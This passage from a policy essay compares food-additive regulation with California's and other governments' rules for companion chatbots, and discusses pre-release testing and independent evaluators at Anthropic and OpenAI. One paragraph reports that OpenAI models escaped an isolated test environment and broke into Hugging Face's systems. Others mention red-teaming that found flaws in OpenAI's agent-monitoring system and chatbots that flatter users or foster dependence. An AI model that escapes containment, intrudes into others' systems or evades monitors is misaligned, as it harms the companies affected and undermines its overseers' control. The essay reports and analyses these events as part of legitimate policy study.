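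An earlier draft of California's law would have produced more useful evidence than the final version. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the draft required operators to count how many times a chatbot itself brought up suicide, and to undergo regular third-party audits. It also required them to take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use, which were the provisions most relevant to emotional dependence. Industry groups and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organization, opposed the draft, and the final law has none of these provisions. It mostly addresses crises and deception, where the case for action does not depend on the disputed studies of loneliness.

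### The bill that would have moved the burden

AB 1064 would have gone much further. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote the bill, and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, sponsored it. It would have barred operators from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain behavior, including encouraging self-harm, violence, drug use or disordered eating, offering therapy without professional supervision, and engaging in sexual conversation. The list also included prioritizing validation of the user's beliefs over factual accuracy or the child's safety, and maximizing engagement at the expense of the other safeguards.

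Most rules for AI require someone to show that a product caused harm. Before letting children use a chatbot, an operator under AB 1064 would have needed grounds for believing that it could not foreseeably behave harmfully. Because the test concerned what a chatbot could do rather than how often it would do so, the bill was closer to a hazard rule than a risk rule.

Operators would have struggled to meet a strict reading of that test, because language models do not give the same answer every time. If a company ran 300,000 test conversations without one harmful reply, it could conclude only that such replies probably occur in fewer than one conversation in 100,000. A service that handles a million conversations a day might still produce ten harmful replies a day. The word "foreseeably" could have made the test easier to meet, since a court might have decided that a careful operator could not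 foresee a very rare failure.

Opponents stressed practical difficulties. CCIA (2025), a trade group for computer and communications companies, led a coalition that objected to vague definitions and warned that the bill would put children's privacy at risk. The coalition also argued that nobody can determine the facts on many topics, and that an operator might reasonably go along with a seven-year-old's belief in Santa Claus. NetChoice (2025), another trade group, predicted in its *One Big Beautiful Veto Request Letter* that companies would drop products for children, including educational ones, while children went on using chatbots designed for adults. This is a serious objection, though the companies that made it would have had to pay for the safeguards.

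The bill's supporters replied that children were already using companion chatbots without adequate protection, and that companies had chosen to imitate intimacy because it holds users' attention. They had also narrowed the bill considerably. According to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025), the original version would have required developers to classify their systems by potential harm to children and banned some facial recognition and social scoring tools.

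Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on the day he signed SB 243. He called the interactions it addressed "abhorrent" but said its restrictions were so broad that they might amount to a total ban for minors, who he said need to learn to use AI safely. Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed a multimillion-dollar lobbying campaign. The legislature did not override the veto and dropped the matter from its agenda in January 2026, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1064* (2026).

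### Adam's Law

Newsom promised to work on a narrower bill, and the result was SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. It passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla. Even OpenAI supported it, saying it "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools" (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

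The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires operators to determine users' ages, mainly from a signal from the device or app store, or apply most of the children's protections to everyone. From July 1, 2027, an operator must assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified companion and take reasonable steps to reduce them. By default, a child will be able to talk with it for at most one hour at a time and two hours a day. The chatbot may not send push notifications or remember earlier conversations, with some exceptions on memory for those aged 16 and 17. Only a parent can change these settings.

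When a companion talks with a child, operators must also take reasonable measures to stop it from expressing romantic interest, claiming to have feelings or be conscious, flattering the child excessively, discouraging breaks or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. Several of these items come from AB 1064, but the standard is different. An operator that takes reasonable measures complies even if a harmful reply gets through, and the state or the family has to prove that the measures were not reasonable. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children can sue for actual harm, but emotional harm must amount to serious distress.

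The research supports some of these rules better than others. Kirk and colleagues designed their relationship-seeking models to simulate emotion and claim lived experience, and those models increased attachment, at least in adults. Children would also lose little from a ban on such claims, so the threshold formula justifies acting on modest evidence. No comparable evidence supports the time limits. People in the trials usually talked for five to ten minutes a day, and Fang and colleagues' heaviest user averaged less than half an hour. The two-hour limit may be sensible, but it is based on judgment.

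The memory rule could harm children who already use a companion. *Irresponsible Counselors* describes Replika users who felt intense loss when the company changed or ended the relationship abruptly. A child attached to a chatbot that remembers every conversation may find in July 2027 that it no longer does. Food companies don't face this problem when they remove a dye. Legislators could have reduced the risk by making the change gradual.

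When an operator finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, the statute requires it to notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, connect the child directly to a crisis line, or do both. The operator need not notify a parent if doing so could put the child in serious danger. News coverage has simplified these rules, with Lecher reporting that operators must alert parents to a threat of self-harm. A separate provision requires operators to notify a parent, where practicable, if they know that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot.

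SB 1119 also seems to leave operators with no specific duty to remind minors to take breaks in the first half of 2027. It deletes SB 243's rules for known minors, including the break reminders, and does not delay the deletion. California laws normally take effect on January 1 of the following year, but the replacement rules start in July. The general crisis protocol stays in force.

The new law will give outsiders limited information. Large operators must have an independent audit by 2029 and every two years after that, but they need to publish only a high-level summary, not the full reports. Operators with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032, which may leave out many specialist companion services. According to CalMatters (2026), legislators removed three provisions from earlier versions: a general duty not to pose an unreasonable risk to minors, an annual public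 report by the attorney general, and punitive damages.

### The bills that stalled

AB 2023 was the Assembly's counterpart to SB 1119. The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2026) acknowledged in its analysis of the bill that the full effects of turning to AI for human connection "are unknown", and cited research that recommended both further study and safeguards. The bill had become redundant, and LegiScan's *CA AB2023* (2026) records that it moved to the inactive file at Senator Padilla's request the day before the Senate gave SB 1119 its final vote.

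AB 1988 dealt with a narrower problem. The version analyzed in the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Companion Chatbots* (2026) would have required operators to interrupt a conversation after two credible expressions of crisis within 72 hours and direct the user to the national suicide and crisis line. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026) argued for action by citing clinicians who had seen companions apparently worsen some patients' mental health. The interruption might have led people to trained counselors, or it might have cut off the only conversation someone was willing to have. Data that operators would have reported from 2028 might have helped show which was more common. The bill's author canceled its final hearing in June, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026).

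### Other states

New York acted before California. Its 2025 law requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind all users, including adults, that they are not talking with a human. The state's attorney general enforces it, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that New York's definition refers to a chatbot that remembers users and starts conversations unprompted, while California's slightly broader definition has no such conditions.

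In August 2025, Illinois barred companies from offering AI therapy but let licensed professionals use AI for supporting tasks. California's SB 1119 has a similar rule for children, with an exception for products that the FDA regulates as medical devices. A company must therefore go through the FDA, which requires evidence, if it wants its chatbot to treat a child's depression, but not if the chatbot only offers friendship.

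### Free speech and federal pre-emption

Companies can challenge chatbot laws under the First Amendment, but courts have not decided whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In May 2025 the federal judge in the *Garcia* case declined to rule, at that early stage, that the output was protected. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, leaving the question open.

The answer matters most for rules about what a companion may say. NetChoice warned that AB 1064's requirement to prioritize factual accuracy would invite a challenge, because the state would in effect be judging which statements are true. SB 1119 dropped that requirement, but its bans on flattery and on expressing romantic interest still depend on the content of a reply. The state would probably argue that it is regulating product design and protecting children. The disclosure rules are easier to defend than the vague Texas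 food warning.

California's earlier laws on children's internet use have had mixed success in court. The Senate Judiciary Committee noted in April 2025 that courts had blocked the state's restrictions on addictive social media feeds and its design code for children's services. A federal appeals court let most of the feed restrictions go ahead that September. When a device's age signal is unavailable, SB 1119 uses the feed law's method of determining age, so a later ruling against that method could affect the chatbot law too. Most of SB 1119's duties begin in July 2027, which gives companies time to sue before they must comply.

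Congress has considered both restricting AI companions and limiting states' power to regulate AI. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify users' ages. It resembled AB 1064 but had no exception for chatbots that could be shown to be safe. Earlier that year, some Republicans tried to stop states from regulating AI for several years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill.

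In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for a proposal to Congress for a national framework that would pre-empt conflicting state laws but leave state protections for children in place. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and California enacted SB 1119 nine months later. The exception for children gives SB 1119 some political protection. SB 243 is more exposed because its crisis protocol, right to sue and annual reports also cover adults. If Congress or a court displaced SB 243 before the first reports are due in July 2027, California would not receive them.

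## How far the comparison between additives and AI holds

California's SB 1119 borrows a principle from food law by requiring operators to assess the risks of a companion chatbot before offering it to children, much as manufacturers must study an additive before the FDA will approve it. Food regulators can apply this principle because an additive has a fixed chemical formula and a measurable dose. A chatbot has neither, and it differs from an additive in several other ways that limit what lawmakers can learn from the additive cases.

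### A product that changes during the study

Red No. 3 is the same molecule that federal officials listed in 1907, so in 2025 the FDA could rely on rat studies published in 1987. Some additives vary more (titanium dioxide powders differ in particle size), but AI companies replace or retrain their models within months. The American nonprofit METR evaluates advanced AI models. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, covered the models Anthropic had in mid-July. Six weeks before the review came out, METR had published its tests of a later release, Claude Opus 5.5.

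METR had inside access and worked quickly, but most researchers take longer. If a company replaced its model every six months, a two-year study, the length of a rat feeding trial, would span four generations of the product. The meta-analysis that found AI and people about equally persuasive relied heavily on models that companies had already replaced.

Findings about mechanisms last longer. Once scientists understood what saccharin does in rat urine, they could reinterpret decades of feeding studies. Similarly, the finding that AI lost its lead over coached debaters when it had to write at human length and speed may hold for future models, because they too will be able to write more, and faster, than people. Kirk and colleagues randomly varied one design feature, warmth toward the user, and their result may also apply to later models. A law that regulates features should therefore stay effective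 longer than one that relies on tests of a named model. It could still fail if a future model were more persuasive than people even in short, slow replies.

### What counts as a dose

Researchers have measured exposure to chatbots by minutes per day, by words about a particular subject and by how strongly a model seeks a relationship. California's new limits for children are in hours. These measures can give very different results. An hour spent on algebra counts the same toward a time limit as an hour spent confiding in a companion chatbot. A time limit would also ignore how much an AI says in that time, which accounted for most of its lead over the debaters.

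Without an agreed unit of dose, nobody can find a no observed adverse effect level and divide it by 100 to get an acceptable intake. Toxicologists usually take the shortcut of testing very high doses, but this is also unreliable if harm doesn't rise steadily with dose. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, moderately relationship-seeking versions of the AI produced more attachment than the most extreme one, so testing only the extreme version would have understated the problem. Researchers therefore need to test several levels of a feature, which means recruiting more people.

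### Who stands in for the users

AI trials test people, so they avoid the best-known weakness of additive research, its reliance on rats. But they still use substitutes, such as paid adults for children, fictitious funds for people's savings, and a 100-point opinion scale for votes. The gap between these substitutes and real life can be large. In the basic income experiment, a single conversation in which the AI argued openly shifted opinion about ten times as much as eight weeks of ordinary use in which it argued covertly, though some of that difference may come from how openly the AI argued.

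Companies use substitutes that are further removed from ordinary users. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, explains how the company checks models between training and release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, OpenAI replays records of past sessions with its coding tool to see how a new model behaves, and runs automated attacks on its most advanced models. Its staff also use a model in their daily work before its public release. These methods suit the failures OpenAI worries about most, such as a model that evades security limits, but they would reveal little about emotional dependence. The user in a recorded session cannot become attached to the new model, and software company employees are a poor substitute for a lonely 14-year-old.

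### Benefits to the people at risk

A regulator who bans a food dye can almost ignore what consumers lose. A chatbot may comfort the same person whose friendships it displaces, so its closest parallel among the additives is saccharin, which many diabetics wanted to keep.

Suppose a companion service has a million users, noticeably helps 30,000 of them and seriously harms 1,000. A ban would be worthwhile only if one serious harm outweighed 30 cases of help. A design rule, such as forbidding the chatbot to claim feelings, might prevent half the harms and remove a tenth of the benefits. It would then be worthwhile if one harm outweighed just six cases of help. These numbers are invented, since nobody has real ones, but they show why a regulator could justify a design rule on much weaker evidence than a ban. Regulators rarely have this option with additives, because a chemist cannot remove the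 harmful property of a dye molecule and leave the color.

The 1958 food law is a poor template for regulating AI because it bars the FDA from weighing an additive's benefits. The FDA does weigh a drug's benefits against its risks, and drug makers must show that their products work. Under the drug standard, a maker of companion chatbots would have to show that they reduce loneliness over months, which no trial has yet done.

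### Permission to speak

The First Amendment barely protects the sale of a dye, and courts have not decided how far it protects a chatbot's output. If they treat the output as speech, a requirement to get approval before release would run into the rule against prior restraint, which reflects American courts' long-standing hostility to making speakers get the government's permission first. In that case, contested evidence, which was enough for West Virginia's dye ban, would probably not be enough to justify a rule about what a chatbot may tell people.

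The states would probably answer that they are regulating the design of a product. That argument is strongest for features such as push notifications and memory, and weakest for flattery and expressions of romantic interest, because an official has to read the words to know whether the company broke the rule.

### Who holds the evidence

Anyone can buy candy, measure the dye in it and feed the dye to rats, but academics don't have the same freedom to study ChatGPT. Velez and colleagues had to build their own imitation of it to study the effects of covert persuasion, and the best figures on how often people ask Claude about elections came from Anthropic, Claude's developer.

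The companies' control over the data also gives them a research opportunity that food makers never had, because they can randomly assign users to different versions of a chatbot. In the year-long study of Character.AI users, more intensive use was associated with a fall in well-being of about 0.02 standard deviations. A randomized trial would need roughly 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. Most universities could not afford a trial of that size, but the two groups together would be less than 1% of the users of a service with ten million. If lawmakers required companies to run such trials and publish the results, the evidence about chatbots could become better than the evidence about most additives.

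Trials that compare two versions of a chatbot cannot measure the effect of having chatbots at all, and people who don't use them are becoming scarce. The precision of a comparison between users and non-users depends on the two groups' shares of the sample, multiplied together. If half the sample uses chatbots, the product is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If 95% do, it is 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.0475, so researchers need about five times as many people for the same precision. Even with a larger sample, the remaining 5% would probably be unusual in age, income or attitude to technology. Saccharin researchers faced a milder version of this in the 1970s, when most Americans had already used artificial sweeteners.

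### How much evidence a rule needs

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argued that demanding too much proof before regulating leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. They noted that calls for "evidence-based policy" helped delay action on tobacco in the 1960s and on fossil fuels in the 1980s. They proposed that regulation should first aim to produce evidence, and listed 15 measures for doing this, including independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protections. They found that Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, South Korea, the UK and the United States could all do much more.

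The history of additives supports Casper and colleagues' diagnosis better than their remedy. American regulators allowed brominated vegetable oil in soda for 54 years on the ground that more research was needed, so a rule that only generates evidence can become a way to delay. Casper and colleagues' measures would need deadlines and a default that takes effect if the evidence never arrives. The cyclamate ban was adopted within days of one rat study and has outlasted most of the evidence for it, so people who favor a high bar for evidence can cite it to show that an early rule can be hard to correct.

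Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) took a more conciliatory line in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science*. The twenty researchers, some of whom disagree sharply about AI's dangers, wrote that policy should use scientific evidence and also help generate it. They treated expert disagreement as a reason for governments to speed up research through steps such as testing before release, monitoring afterwards and legal protection for outside investigators.

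The two papers recommend similar things in practice, but Casper and colleagues worry more about who benefits from waiting. Neither paper fully settles what a government should do while it waits for more research, which does not always end a dispute, as the opposite verdicts on titanium dioxide show.

More than 100 experts wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with advisers nominated by 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU. It uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the problem that AI's abilities grow quickly while evidence of its risks emerges slowly. As One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma* summarizes it, waiting for perfect evidence isn't always possible, but acting on too little also carries risks.

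One reply is that governments can also write a rule now that tightens automatically if a test crosses a stated threshold. Several AI companies already use such thresholds internally. A threshold usefully commits people to a response in advance, but they can still disagree about whether the evidence has reached it. Anthropic, for example, set an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The underlying measurement could support either conclusion. METR's best estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) noted that the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how analysts treated the benchmarks.

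The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option. He argued that people believe the principle gives guidance only because they notice some of the risks and overlook others. His argument fits companion chatbots well, since some families link them to suicides while some users credit them with stopping suicidal thoughts.

The usual reply is that strong precaution suits new products. This works for a dye that nobody has sold yet and for AI features that companies have not introduced, but it is harder to apply to existing chatbots because people already depend on them. Sunstein himself accepted a precautionary rule for catastrophic risks, but few disputes about persuasion or companionship would qualify.

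### Approval before release

Two research groups have proposed borrowing from the FDA, and both drew more on its rules for drugs and medical devices than on food law. In *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, based in London, recommended that developers of the most general AI models prove safety to a regulator at set points, including before release. Regulators would examine the evidence directly, and mandatory industry fees would help pay for their work. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), by the AI Now Institute in New York, was more cautious about copying the agency but stressed that, because the FDA can keep a product off the market, companies produce information about it that would otherwise not exist. The history of food additives before 1958 supports this.

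Critics object that a license would favor large companies. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2023 that licensing was neither feasible nor effective. The cost of training a model of a given ability keeps falling, so more people could build one without permission, while companies that obeyed would face less competition. This objection is strong against a license for every capable model but weaker against one for companion services, which need app stores, payment systems and a public name to reach many children.

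A regulator would also have trouble defining what it was approving. The FDA clears an ingredient for a particular use, but the same chatbot helps with homework, answers questions about a ballot and comforts someone after a funeral, and testing it for one of these uses provides little evidence about the others. Timing is also a problem, because a review under the FDA's proposed rule for GRAS notices could take 360 days with both extensions, longer than many models stay current. Companies might release models less often as a result, which some supporters of approval would welcome.

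Approval at release would also miss some dangers completely. In July 2026, during an internal security test, OpenAI models escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to 日本時事新聞, a research model that OpenAI never planned to release was mainly responsible. METR had argued in January 2025 that testing before public deployment is an inadequate framework because a model can be dangerous while only its developer uses it. Persuasion and emotional dependence require users, so a checkpoint at release makes sense for them, but a short test would miss harms that build up over months. A company could first release a new companion to a limited, randomly chosen group, with permission that expires after a fixed period unless the company reports the results. Without the fixed period, this would repeat the interim permission for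 brominated vegetable oil.

OpenAI has moved toward some of these ideas. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company asked governments to strengthen public institutions so that they can evaluate models before deployment. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), it has since suggested that every developer should have to show adequate safeguards before passing agreed limits on ability, but it left open both the limits and how to pass the check. Part of its reasoning is that a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. That is plausible, but an established developer would also find such checks easier to pass than a newcomer would.

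### Who should run the tests

Manufacturers pay for most additive studies, and their interest influences the conclusions when results are ambiguous, as it did in the equivocal rat studies of new medicines. This influence is limited because official guidelines fix the number of animals, the length of the study and the tissues to examine, and because the regulator can reread the data. Even the diet industry's own rat study of saccharin counted against the sweetener.

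The nearest equivalent in AI is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says it can guide a developer's own decisions and let regulators check compliance, and points out that an explicit argument is easier for outsiders to attack. But no guideline yet dictates what a safety case must contain, so the developer chooses both the tests and the reasoning. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

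OpenAI's November document requires a safety review before staff can use a research model and another before the public can. An internal advisory group may examine the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Outsiders test the most capable models before release. This is more checking than a food company does when it decides privately that an ingredient is GRAS, but OpenAI still makes the final judgment on its own product.

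Outside reviewers do find mistakes. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied on a survey of how staff used the models, but METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but only because of other evidence, and judged the evidence in the report inadequate. A METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organization, also spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

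In October 2026 Anthropic went further and gave a METR team access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It also sets conditions for independence, such as holding no shares in the company under evaluation. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that six evaluators moved in and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. METR took no payment for its first large assessment, only free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In that respect METR is more independent than the expert panels that food companies choose to judge their own ingredients.

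Anthropic could still redact any information that was not already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as protecting information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, so readers know how much is missing but cannot check the reasoning. A new food ingredient could not qualify as GRAS this way, because the data that establish its safety have to be public.

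METR's access exposed a difference between what Anthropic knew and what it announced. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reported that in August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and called a higher figure plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was accurate but made readers too confident that the figure was well below two. Without an outside reader, nobody beyond the company would have known.

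OpenAI announced its own arrangement in mid-November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will each work inside the company on an agreed subject and publish independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay of a few months would matter little for a study of a dye, but an AI company may have replaced the model by then.

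FDA officials also see trade secrets hidden from the public, but they can refuse an additive based on them. The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI can only publish, and their access depends on the companies' continued agreement. A government body with legal access to the same data would not need that agreement, but it would need staff as expert as METR's, and the FDA already struggles to keep up with food ingredients.

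None of this yet produces much evidence about persuasion or emotional dependence. METR's published work concentrates on dangerous abilities, misbehaving AI agents and automated research. On persuasion, legal duties seem to have achieved more than voluntary access. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of tracked risks in 2025, but the Frontier Governance Framework it published in 2026 to meet Californian and European requirements covers harmful manipulation. The closest thing to an outside check on emotional dependence is the independent audit that SB 1119 requires of large companion services, and the first of those is not due until 2029.
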